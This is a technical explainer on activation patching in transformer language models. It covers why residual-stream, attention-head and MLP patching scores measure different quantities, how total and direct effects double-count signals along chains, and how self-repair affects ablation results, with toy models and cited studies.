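# Comparing activation-patching effects across residual streams, attention heads and MLPs

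## What activation patching measures, and on which units

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network matter for a particular output. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. The researcher then runs the network on a slightly different input, overwrites one activation with its saved value, and measures how much the output changes. The method and its close variants are also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis. Activation patching is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained models. Its results usually support a localization claim, which is a claim that a particular part of a model carries out a behaviour.

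Researchers patch parts of a model that range from its combined state at some depth to single layers, attention heads, neurons, and directions in a space of thousands of dimensions. They report all of these patches on one scale, where 0 means that the output did not move and 1 means that it moved all the way to the output of the run that supplied the patch. Whether these scores can be compared to find which part matters most depends on how the parts fit together.

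### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every token position. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

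Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this architecture in a way that most later work on patching takes over. Heads and MLPs do not hand a finished product to the next layer. They add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream. For layer $\ell$, with the heads numbered by $h$:

$$x_\ell^{\text{mid}} = x_{\ell-1} + \sum_h a_{\ell,h}(x_{\ell-1})$$

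$$x_\ell = x_\ell^{\text{mid}} + m_\ell(x_\ell^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that enters the layer, $a_{\ell,h}$ is the output of one head and $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP. (Most models also rescale the stream before each head or MLP takes it as input, a step that *Weight Patching* (2026) writes out explicitly. The outputs still add up in the same way.) Applying the two equations again and again down to the embedding $x_0$ gives the form that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition:

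$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{k \le \ell} \Big( \sum_h a_{k,h} + m_k \Big)$$

A component is anything that contributes a term to this sum, so heads and MLPs are components. The residual stream is not a component because it is the sum itself and, as Elhage and colleagues point out, does no processing. Patching a head replaces one term, while patching the stream replaces the total accumulated up to that point. A head also typically works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

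### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the procedure with a pair of prompts about landmarks. It takes three runs of the model:

1. The clean run, on "The Eiffel Tower is in". The right answer is "Paris", and the researcher saves the activations.
2. The corrupted run, on "The Colosseum is in", where the right answer is "Rome".
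3. The patched run, again on the Colosseum prompt, but with one activation overwritten by its saved value from the clean run.

If the third run outputs "Paris", the patched activation evidently carried something that the answer depends on. The two prompts deliberately share their grammar and subject matter. Both call for a fact about a location, in English, so patching a part of the model that handles only those features has little effect. Patching therefore detects only the parts that handle the difference between the prompts.

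To turn the outcome into a number, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Write $M$ for this metric. The patching effect of a unit $u$ is then

$$E(u) = \frac{M_{\text{patched}}(u) - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The denominator is the gap between the logit differences in the clean and corrupted runs. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, so the gap is 6. A patch that raises the logit difference to 1 closes 3 of those 6 units, so its effect is 0.5. The effect is negative when a clean activation pushes the model further from the clean answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes both the metric and the normalization as standard.

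The model's architecture is a reason to prefer logits to probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the logit difference is, apart from the final rescaling, a linear function of the residual stream. A component that adds a term to the stream therefore changes the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. Its effect on a probability depends on the starting probability, so adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. However, the logit difference can give a positive score to a patch that merely damages the model, because the corrupted model is usually confident in the wrong answer and the damage lowers that answer's logit.

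### Denoising and noising

The procedure above, with clean values going into the corrupted run, is denoising. Noising is the reverse: the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, patches in a corrupted value, and measures how much of the gap the output loses,

$$E_{\text{noise}}(u) = \frac{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{patched}}(u)}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Denoising tests whether the patched activation is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests are not symmetric, using two toy circuits in which a component C depends on components A and B. If C requires both, denoising A alone does not restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, while noising A alone breaks it. If C requires only one of them, denoising A restores the behaviour, and noising A leaves it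 unchanged because B is still intact. The same component in the same circuit can therefore score 0 in one direction and 1 in the other.

In their second toy example, which involves components at different depths, an imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies the information "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Noising identifies the embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already reflects the head's clean output. Someone relying on the denoising scores alone would wrongly conclude that the head contributes nothing.

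### Four ways to enlarge a patch

Patches differ in granularity, which is to say in how much of the model one of them replaces. There are four things to count.

A patch can replace the output of an attention head, an attention layer (all its heads together) or an MLP. It can also replace the residual stream, which sums these outputs.

A patch can cover one layer or several at once. In experiments on factual recall, Zhang and Nanda restore the outputs of five adjacent MLPs together.

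A patch can cover one token position, several, or the whole prompt. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) shows that residual-stream patches at the same layer can have very different effects depending on which positions they cover. The model has to match options to descriptions, and the corrupted prompt swaps the options' names. Patching in clean residual states at the description, state and question tokens changes the score by at most 0.05 at any layer. Patching in clean states at the markers, names and descriptions together restores at least 0.86 at every layer.

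*Dimensions.* A patch can replace a whole vector or only part of it. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model handles a comparison task, compares patching the whole residual stream with patching only its top two principal components, the two directions along which the activations vary most.

The table below lists the usual units, roughly from largest to smallest. The counts are for a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small, which has a 768-dimensional residual stream, 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and 3,072 neurons per MLP.

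| Unit | What the patch replaces | What stays corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after one layer, all positions | 11,520 numbers: the whole state of the model at that depth | Nothing that a later layer takes as input |
| Residual stream after one layer, one position | 768 numbers: the embedding plus all earlier outputs at that position | The stream at the other 14 positions |
| Five adjacent MLPs, one position | 3,840 numbers: five terms of the sum | The embedding, earlier layers, and whatever the other positions supply |
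| One attention layer, one position | 768 numbers: the outputs of 12 heads | The stream that entered the layer |
| One MLP, one position | 768 numbers: one term of the sum | The stream that entered the MLP, including the heads of the same layer |
| One head, one position | 64 numbers, before the head's projection into the stream | The other 11 heads and the stream that entered the layer |
| One neuron, one position | 1 number | The other 3,071 neurons and the stream that entered the MLP |
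| One direction of the stream, one position | 1 number: the stream's coordinate along that direction | Every other direction of the stream |

Everything after the patch runs again on the mixture of clean and corrupted values that the patch leaves behind.

No single measure of size produces this order. Five MLP outputs contain five times as many numbers as the stream at one position, but the stream is the sum of everything that came before, and the five MLP outputs are only five of its terms. A neuron and a direction each have a single value, but many components can contribute to the direction's value. The name of a unit also doesn't determine how large the patch is. Zhang and Nanda patched single heads of GPT-2 small at all token positions at once, on a task where the model must complete a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". *From Correlation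 to Cause* (2026) patched single heads of the same model on the same task, but only at the final position, so a "head effect" in one paper is not the same quantity as in the other.

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. In the comparison-task study, patching a single head into a corrupted stream had almost no effect, so the experimenters patched each head together with the clean stream from the layer below and reported the effect of that clean stream alone as a baseline. The heads were the same in both set-ups, but their scores changed with the activations around them.

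### Coarse to fine

As a rule of thumb, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with coarse patches, such as those of the residual stream, and then moving to finer ones. The last step is path patching, which lets a patch reach only one chosen later component and so shows which components act on each other.

One reason for this order is that it reduces the number of model runs. Every score requires a run, as Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching*, so finer patches soon become impractical. On the 15-token prompt above, sweeping the stream over every layer and position takes 180 runs. Patching every head at every position takes 2,160, and patching every neuron at every position takes more than half a million. *From Correlation to Cause* first sweeps the residual stream to see where the information about the names sits at each depth, then tests individual heads at the final position. It finds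 three heads with high positive effects and one with a strongly negative effect, all known from earlier work on the task. Saving runs matters more in larger models. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies a model that takes images as well as text, had 1,152 heads to test one at a time.

This is advice about the order of a search. A high score for the stream at some position is a reason to examine that position more closely by patching single heads. The lower scores for those heads do not mean that they matter less than the stream.

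### One scale, many questions

In the formula for $E(u)$, the denominator is the same for every unit, but the numerator compares the corrupted run with a different hypothetical run for each one. Patching the residual stream at one position measures how much of the clean answer returns if everything the model has accumulated there so far becomes clean. Patching a head measures how much returns if one term of the sum becomes clean while the other terms stay corrupted. Patching a direction measures how much returns if a single coordinate of the sum changes, whichever components contributed to it.

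In the earlier invented example, where the gap is 6, patching the stream at the last position after layer 10 raises the logit difference from −2 to 3.4, an effect of 0.9. Patching a head in layer 9 at the same position raises it from −2 to −0.8, an effect of 0.2. Dividing by the gap gives both effects the same unit, but the two patches still measure different things. The head's output is one of the terms summed in the stream, so the scores don't show that the stream is four and a half times as important as the head. They also don't show that the head accounts for two ninths of what the stream carries, because the head's 0.2 comes from a run in which the rest of the stream was corrupted.

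TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, has a module called `transformer_lens.patching` with separate functions for patching different units, including head outputs, attention patterns and the outputs of whole attention layers. These functions are all versions of one general function, and the user supplies the metric.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used this library in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* to study why language models fail to count the letters in a word. They patched the residual output of each layer, individual attention heads and MLPs at all token positions, and scored all three with the formula above. They kept only prompt pairs with a gap above 0.5, partly to have a proper range for "ranking components according to their contribution". They interpret a score of 0 as meaning that a component does not contribute to the task. That interpretation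 is too strong for denoising, because a head that contributes only alongside another clean head will also score 0, as in the circuit that needs both A and B.

The same difficulty affects one of their findings. They report only mild restoration, under 5 percent, scattered over many attention layers, and infer that no dedicated head carries the letter count to the end of the prompt and that the information is instead fragmented across several heads. But a handful of specialized heads that work only in combination would also produce such scores, and single-head patches cannot distinguish the two explanations. In either case, a high score for the residual stream in the same layers would not make the heads any less important.

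Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, patched attention layers, MLPs and the residual stream in four models and found similar restoration rates for all three. He left the residual patches out of his main averages and labelled them "diagnostic only", because a residual patch combines a layer's attention and MLP outputs with everything carried forward from earlier layers.

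## Why a residual-stream patch carries everything computed before it

A patch that covers every token position is the clearest example of how much a residual-stream patch carries. It scores 1 at every layer, on every task and in every model, and we can know this without running the experiment.

### Every position at once

Write $X_\ell$ for the whole stream after layer $\ell$, meaning the vectors at all token positions together. The heads and the MLP of the next layer take their input from $X_\ell$ and from nothing else, apart from weights that are the same in every run. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* describes the stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. So each layer is a function of the stream that enters it:

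$$X_{\ell+1} = F_{\ell+1}(X_\ell)$$

The metric $M$ depends only on the final stream $X_L$, through some function $g$. Chaining the remaining layers together gives

$$M = G_\ell(X_\ell), \qquad G_\ell = g \circ F_L \circ \dots \circ F_{\ell+1}$$

The clean run and the corrupted run share the same $G_\ell$. A patch that replaces the whole corrupted stream with the clean one therefore produces

$$M_{\text{patched}} = G_\ell(X_\ell^{\text{clean}}) = M_{\text{clean}}, \qquad E = \frac{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}} = 1$$

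Noising also gives 1, by the same argument. The proof doesn't depend on what the model has learned. If the two prompts give different outputs, a network with random weights scores 1 at every layer, and so does a network with a layer that adds nothing to the stream.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, give a proof along these lines and also ran the experiment. They gave a small model, SmolLM2-135M, the prompt "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced its residual stream with the one from "What is the capital of Australia?". The model answered "Canberra" whichever of its 30 layers they patched, and its next-token probabilities matched those of the Australia run exactly, without even a rounding error. The same happened at all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The two prompts were not carefully matched, but the swap doesn't require that.

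In graph terms, the full residual stream at one depth is a cut, a set of connections that every path from input to output crosses exactly once. Patching the full stream at that depth therefore replaces everything the output depends on.

The guarantee covers only the next token. If the model keeps generating, each new token also passes through the layers below the patch, where the old prompt's activations are still corrupted. *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in its study of how models choose which external tool to call. Editing the last layer's stream changed only the first token of the answer, because later tokens still depended on the unedited prompt.

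The guaranteed score from a full-stream patch can be mistaken for a finding about the model. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) patched TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables. Replacing the full stream recovered about 100 percent of the prediction at each of the 18 layers, which they describe as consistent with "a highly distributed representation". But a model in which one head did all the computation would give the same result. On a second dataset they patched single heads, and the only head whose largest effect was positive recovered 13.2 percent of the gap. The difference between the full-stream and single-head scores isn't evidence that the computation is spread out, because the full-stream patch would recover about 100 percent even if it weren't.

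### One position at a time

A patch at a single position leaves the other positions corrupted, so its score is no longer fixed in advance. The score measures how much of the information needed for the answer is present at that position by that layer, in a form later layers can use. Plotting the score against depth gives the position's residual curve.

The start and end values of these curves are still predictable. The curve for the last position always ends at 1, because the model computes the next token from that final vector alone. If the two prompts differ in a single token, the curve for that token starts at 1, since restoring its embedding restores the clean prompt, and all other curves start at 0. The information must therefore move from the differing token to the last one, and the experiment shows at what depth and through which positions it does so.

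Nanda patches activations in GPT-2 small as it completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", which changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". In the early layers, patching the residual stream at the second subject, the token where the prompts differ, restores the clean answer. In the late layers, patching at the last token restores it instead. The change happens at around layers 7 and 8, where S-Inhibition heads move the information from the second subject to the last token. Nanda says the early and late results were expected, but he finds it interesting that the change is sharp and that the information isn't held at any token in between.

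He also warns that the curves show where the information is, not what the model computes from it. In the known circuit, heads at the second subject detect that the name is a repeat, and the S-Inhibition heads pass this on. A different circuit could produce the same curves by moving the name itself to the last token and checking for repetition there.

Considering more possible answers can reveal more about what a position carries. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) uses prompts that each contain a context and a question about it, and the patch copies the last-position stream from one prompt into a run on another. With Pythia-2.8b, patches before layer 13 changed nothing, while patches after layer 27 made the model output the first prompt's answer with a probability above 80 percent. Patches at some layers in between made the model answer the first prompt's question from the second prompt's context,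 so at those layers the last position carried the question but not yet the answer. A metric that compared only the two original answers would have missed this stage.

Patching an important position at an early layer can still score near 0, because later layers may overwrite what the patch restored. In the matching task of *Deneb-Vritra*, restoring clean states at the option markers before layer 13 has no effect, because attention in layers 13 to 16 brings the corrupted names into the markers again. After layer 16, the same patch repairs the answer fully. Restoring the names themselves works only up to that point.

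*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows the same late rise in a study of instructions that forbid a model to use a certain word. In runs where the model had obeyed, the experimenters replaced the residual stream at one position with the stream from a baseline run. Patching at any layer up to 17 changed the probability of the forbidden word by less than 0.01, while patching at layer 26 raised it by 0.24 and at layer 27 by 0.38. Patching a single layer's attention output never changed it by more than 0.10, so the paper concludes that no single layer's attention output carries the effect. That may be right, but patching the late stream would have a larger effect than patching any single attention output even if one of those outputs caused most of the change, because the stream also contains what later layers computed from that output.

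Because a residual-stream patch carries everything computed before it, the layer where patching has the largest effect is a poor guide to where a computation takes place. Wu and colleagues replaced the last-token residual stream of "What is the weather in Tokyo?" with that of "Hello, how are you today?" in twelve models and noted which layer gave the largest change. In ten of the models, that layer was more than nine tenths of the way through. They rightly do not conclude that the model chooses a tool there.

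One-position scores also obey a simple identity. Denoising one position leaves that position clean and all the others corrupted. Noising all the other positions at the same layer leaves exactly the same state, so the two patched runs have the same output. With $p$ for the position,

$$E(p) = 1 - E_{\text{noise}}(\text{all positions except } p)$$

A denoising score of 0.3 at the last token means that corrupting the rest of the stream at that depth would move the metric 0.7 of the way from its clean value to its corrupted value. Corrupting only the last token would not necessarily move it 0.3 of the way.

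### A toy model

A model with one head and one MLP is enough to show how the residual curve and the component scores come apart. A source token carries a number $s$, which is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Head A copies $s$ to the last position, where it becomes $u$. MLP B, which comes after A, takes $u$ as input and adds $v = 0.6u$. The output is

$$y = 0.4u + v$$

The clean output is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 and the corrupted output is 0, so the gap is 1 and every output in the table equals the corresponding patching effect.

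| Clean value patched into the corrupted run | $u$ | $v$ | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-position stream before A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last-position stream after A | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Last-position stream after B | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Output of head A | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Output of MLP B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Patching the last position before A has no effect, because that position contains nothing about $s$ yet and A then copies in the corrupted value. After A, the patch supplies a clean $u$, and B computes a clean $v$ from it. Patching B alone supplies the clean $v$ but leaves $u$ at 0, so the output lacks the 0.4 that $u$ contributes without passing through B.

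The source token's own curve is the reverse, 1 before A and 0 afterwards, because nothing after A takes the source token as input.

### Layer-to-layer differences

Since the last position's curve begins at 0 and ends at 1, it is tempting to treat the rise at each layer as that layer's contribution. Write $E_\ell$ for the score of the last-position stream after layer $\ell$. The rises add up to the whole gap:

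$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (E_\ell - E_{\ell-1}) = E_L - E_0 = 1$$

This method does not divide the gap fairly among the layers. In the toy model, it assigns 1 to head A and 0 to MLP B, even though B supplies 0.6 of the clean output and patching B alone has an effect of 0.6.

The zero is not a quirk of the toy model. Take any MLP and any position $p$, and compare patching the stream at $p$ immediately before the MLP with patching it immediately after. In the first case, the MLP's input at $p$ is clean. An MLP processes each position separately, so its output at $p$ is also clean, and the stream after it is

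$$x_p^{\text{mid, clean}} + m\big(x_p^{\text{mid, clean}}\big) = x_p^{\text{clean}}$$

which is exactly what the second patch puts there. The other positions are corrupted in both cases. From this point on the two runs are identical, so they have the same score and the difference is 0. It makes no difference how much the MLP does.

This method would hide the effects of some MLPs in real models. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) patched attention and MLP layers in a version of Qwen3-4B to find out how it weighs near-term against long-term rewards. The MLPs of layers 31 and 35 were among the four components with the largest effects, but this method would give both an effect of 0. In the tool-choice study, the last MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B each have an effect of −0.24 at the last token, because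 they lower the score of the tool that the model is about to name. The residual curve doesn't show these effects, since the last-position stream scores 1 both just before and just after each MLP.

With MLPs ruled out, the differences between successive patching effects can reflect only attention, the one operation that moves information between positions. They reflect only part of what attention does. Patching the last position just before an attention layer makes that position clean, but the heads still read corrupted information from other positions. Patching it just after the layer makes the heads' outputs there clean too. The increase in effect from the first patch to the second comes from what the heads bring from other positions, and only to the extent that those positions differ between the clean and corrupted runs.

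This leaves out some heads that are central to the task. In Nanda's example, heads called name movers write the answer by attending from the last token to the name that is not repeated and copying it into the output. S-Inhibition heads add a signal at the last token that steers the name movers away from the repeated name. The two candidate names come before the second subject, so the activations there are the same in both runs. Once the last position is clean, a name mover therefore computes almost exactly its clean output, and the curve hardly rises at that head's layer.

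Measurements by Wu and colleagues suggest that the same thing happens in larger models. In Qwen 3 4B, they swapped the last token's residual stream between requests that call for different tools and measured how much of the gap this closed.

| After layer | Effect of the last-token stream | Rise since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.00 | |
| 18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 19 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 21 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
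| 23 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 28 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| 35 (last) | 1.00 | 0.17 |

Layer 24 adds only 0.01 to the curve, but in a separate experiment on the same model, patching that layer's attention output at the last token had an effect of 0.41. Similarly, Gemma 3 4B's curve rises by only 0.08 over layers 22 and 23 together, but layer 23's attention output has an effect of 0.44. The two experiments may not have used the same prompt pairs, so the numbers need not match exactly, but the discrepancy is large. The last token probably already carries most of what determines where the heads attend by this point, so patching the stream before these layers is enough to make the heads produce most of their new output.

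At positions other than the last, a difference can also be negative. If a head copies information away from a token, patching that token after the head has run can't change what the head copied. Head A therefore appears twice in the toy model, as a rise from 0 to 1 at the last position and a fall from 1 to 0 at the source token.

The differences can suggest where to look for heads that move information. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, the last-token curve rose most at layer 20, from 0.09 to 0.55, so the experimenters patched that layer's heads one by one, with the whole attention layer as a reference.

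Patching only the residual stream can miss what individual layers contribute. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) studies how Llama 3.1 8B switches between answering from the text in its prompt and answering from what it learned in training. Residual patches showed that the switch had taken place by layer 16, but other experiments were needed to find that attention layers 13 to 16 had brought in the instruction and that layer 24 suppresses an answer.

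### Components that replace almost everything

The guaranteed scores described so far apply to patches of the residual stream. But patching a component can also give a nearly guaranteed score if its output makes up nearly everything that later layers use.

The first MLP of GPT-2 small is the best-known case. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which worked out the circuit for the John-and-Mary task, knocked out each MLP in turn. Knocking out the first one changed the sign of the logit difference, so the wrong name got a higher logit than the right one. Knocking out any other single MLP had little effect. Someone ranking components by effect would put the first MLP near the top and might conclude that it does something specific to indirect objects.

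*Copy Suppression* (2023) deleted the original token embedding from the residual stream after the first MLP had added its output. Over 3,000 documents, the model's average prediction loss went from 3.047 to 3.044, a very slight improvement. Later layers evidently depend little on the embedding once they have the first MLP's output, and Nanda accordingly describes this MLP as an extended embedding. Patching it at a token is therefore close to replacing the token itself, so a large effect mostly confirms that the model's answer depends on that token.

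In the tool-choice study, Wu and colleagues took 16 pairs of requests for different tools and patched corrupted values into the clean run at every token where the two requests differ. In Qwen 3 4B, replacing either the first layer's attention output or its MLP output moved the result by 0.99 of the gap. Because each patch nearly replaces one request with the other, they treat both numbers as upper bounds and say that the result cannot show where the model chooses its tool.

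The same two patches in Gemma 3 4B had effects of 0.01 for attention and 0.34 for the MLP. Both models choose between tools, and the patched units have the same names and positions in the architecture. The attention effects of 0.99 and 0.01 show at most that the content of the request depends heavily on the first attention layer's output in Qwen and hardly at all in Gemma. They don't show where either model chooses the tool.

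## Why effects along a chain count the same signal more than once

In the toy model, head A supplies 0.4 of the output directly and 0.6 through MLP B, so patching A alone has an effect of 1 and patching B alone has an effect of 0.6. These effects add up to 1.6, although the total gap to close is only 1. Both measurements are correct, but the 0.6 that travels from A through B is counted in both.

### Total and direct effects

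An ordinary patch measures a component's total effect, because everything after the component runs again with the new value. The direct effect is the part of that effect that reaches the output without passing through later components. Patching in A's clean value while holding B at its corrupted output measures A's direct effect. This gives $u = 1$, $v = 0$ and an output of 0.4. Nothing comes after B, so its direct and total effects are the same.

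| Component | Total effect | Direct effect | Effect through later components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| MLP B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The direct effects add up to the whole gap. Ranking the components by direct effect instead of total effect reverses the order, putting B first instead of A. A is still the better choice for someone who wants to control the answer by changing one component, but B writes most of the answer.

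Longer chains inflate the sum further. Suppose $n$ components form a chain in which each copies the output of the one before, and only the last writes to the model's output. Patching any of them fully restores the clean answer, so each has a total effect of 1 and the sum is $n$, even though they all carry the same signal. The last component has a direct effect of 1, and the others have a direct effect of 0.

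There is a general rule for models in which every step is linear. Divide the gap among the routes from input to output, and let route $p$ carry a share $w_p$ and pass through $k_p$ components. The total effect $T_i$ of component $i$ is the sum of the shares of all routes that pass through it. Adding up the components counts each route once for every component on it:

$$\sum_i T_i = \sum_p k_p \, w_p$$

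The shares sum to 1, so the right-hand side is the average number of components on a route, weighted by how much each route carries. For the toy model it is $1 \times 0.4 + 2 \times 0.6 = 1.6$. A large sum of total effects may therefore mean only that the routes are long. Direct effects avoid this problem because each route has only one last component. In real models, which are not linear, the sum also includes interactions between components.

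Adding the effects of heads in the same layer cannot count a signal twice in this way, because none of these heads takes another's output as input. Nanda similarly notes that in attribution patching, a linear estimate of patching effects, the scores of the heads in layer 7 add up to the score of the whole attention layer, but the score of a head in layer 7 cannot be added to that of a head in layer 8.

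### The same excess in medical statistics

Statisticians met this problem in mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an exposure's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Carter, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, define the natural indirect effect as the change in the outcome when the exposure stays fixed and only the mediator changes between the values it would take with and without the exposure. A denoising patch makes the same kind of change, with the prompt as the exposure and the patched component as the mediator. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives the "proportion mediated", which corresponds to the patching effect.

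When one mediator affects another, the proportions of an effect attributed to each can add up to more than 100 percent. *The effect of acupuncture on exercise capacity in patients with COPD* analyses a randomized trial in people with a chronic lung disease. Acupuncture increased their six-minute walking distance by about 82 metres compared with a placebo. Reduced leg fatigue accounted for 42.1 percent of the gain and reduced breathlessness for 88.1 percent, a total of 130.2 percent. Treated as a single joint mediator, the two accounted for 107.0 percent, which exceeds 100 because the estimate of the remaining direct effect was slightly negative. The estimates are imprecise, but the separate figures clearly can't be shares of a single total.

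The overlap can be larger still. *Semaglutide and cardiovascular risk reduction* analyzed a trial of a weight-loss drug and estimated that body weight and waist circumference jointly explained 12.3 percent of the benefit, less than either explained alone. Adding the two separate figures would therefore give more than twice the joint estimate, though that estimate has a confidence interval of −42.6 to 92.6 percent.

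Conventional mediation studies also depend on untestable assumptions, such as the absence of unmeasured common causes. A researcher who patches a network doesn't need these assumptions, because patching sets the mediator's value directly. But the double counting remains even when the effects are measured exactly, as the toy model shows. There are two remedies, both with equivalents in interpretability research. One is to treat several mediators as a block, and a more ambitious one is to estimate the effect along each pathway. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) addresses the second.

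### How to measure a direct effect

The simplest method swaps a head's output at the very end of the run. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) let the model run normally, then subtract the head's output from the final residual stream and add a replacement. No later component receives the replacement, so the change in the model's output is the head's direct effect. To measure the indirect effect, they replace the head's output during the run and put the original back at the end. Replacing it throughout gives the total effect.

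Direct logit attribution needs only one run. It takes the component's output $c_i$ at the last position and projects it onto the direction that separates the two candidate answers:

$$a_i = \frac{c_i \cdot (w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{wrong}})}{\sigma}$$

Here $w_{\text{right}}$ and $w_{\text{wrong}}$ are the vectors that map the final stream to the logits of the two answers, and $\sigma$ is the scale of the final normalization. Because the stream is a sum, the contributions of all components, the embedding and any constant terms add up to the logit difference. Each contribution is computed from a single run, so it includes whatever the component writes on both prompts. Subtracting the corrupted run's $a_i$ from the clean run's, with $\sigma$ held fixed, gives the direct effect of a patch in logits.

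Path patching is more general, since it can isolate the effect of one component on any later one. To test a route from a sender head to a receiver:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and save the heads' outputs.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the second prompt and all other heads held at their original outputs. Save the input that now arrives at the receiver.
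3. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's input with the saved one, let everything after the receiver run normally, and measure the change in the output.

If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits.

A component's direct effect depends on which other components the researcher holds fixed in step 2. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, follow a common convention and freeze only the attention heads, which lets MLPs respond to the patch. Under that convention, head A in the toy model would have a direct effect of 1 instead of 0.4, because B is an MLP. Two papers can therefore report different direct effects for the same head just because the researchers froze different components.

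### What direct effects miss

A component that acts only through other components has a direct effect of 0, even if the answer depends heavily on it. This is true of the first nine relays in the chain of ten. It is also true of any head that writes only at earlier token positions, because the model computes its next token from the last position alone. Ranking by direct effect therefore favours late components at the final token.

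Merullo and colleagues used path patching to get around this. They studied how GPT-2 Medium answers questions such as what colour the pencil is, given a sentence that lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. They first patched paths to the logits and found mover heads, which copy a colour into the output and sit mostly in the last third of the model. They then patched paths to the mover heads' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Only this second step revealed three "content gatherer" heads in layers 11 and 12, which bring information about the question to the last position.

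To check the role of these heads, Merullo and colleagues blocked the heads' attention to the relevant words of the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 percent, about the same as random guessing among the three colours. Blocking randomly chosen heads in the same layers left accuracy at 49.9 percent. A list of only the heads that write the answer would have omitted these heads, although they determine what the answer is.

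The choice of effect can also change what a head appears to do. Gould and colleagues examined a head in Pythia-1.4B that turns an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They replaced its output with its output on random text and looked at the passages where this made the model's predictions worse. Passages that called for the next item in a series accounted for 33 percent of the head's benefit by direct effect, 30 percent by total effect and only 5.8 percent by indirect effect. The researchers take the low indirect share as some evidence that later components matter little to the head's work on series. That doesn't quite follow, because the percentages show how each benefit divides among kinds of text, not how large it is, and a small share of a large indirect benefit could still exceed a third of a small direct one.

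### Self-repair

Later components can also reduce a total effect. When a researcher removes or changes a component, others often shift in the opposite direction, so the output changes less than the component's own contribution would suggest. This is called self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) recount in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that McGrath and colleagues observed it between layers of the model Chinchilla 7B in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

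In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a lost contribution a model recovers, using the John-and-Mary task and six Pythia models of different sizes. In each model, they zeroed the outputs of enough of the heads that attend to the right name and raise its logit to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. The same accounting applies to patching in values from another prompt. They then repeated the experiment while holding two groups of heads at their clean outputs: "backup" heads, which contribute more after the zeroing, and copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict.

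| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed (logits) | Fall in the logit difference | Fall with backup and suppression heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
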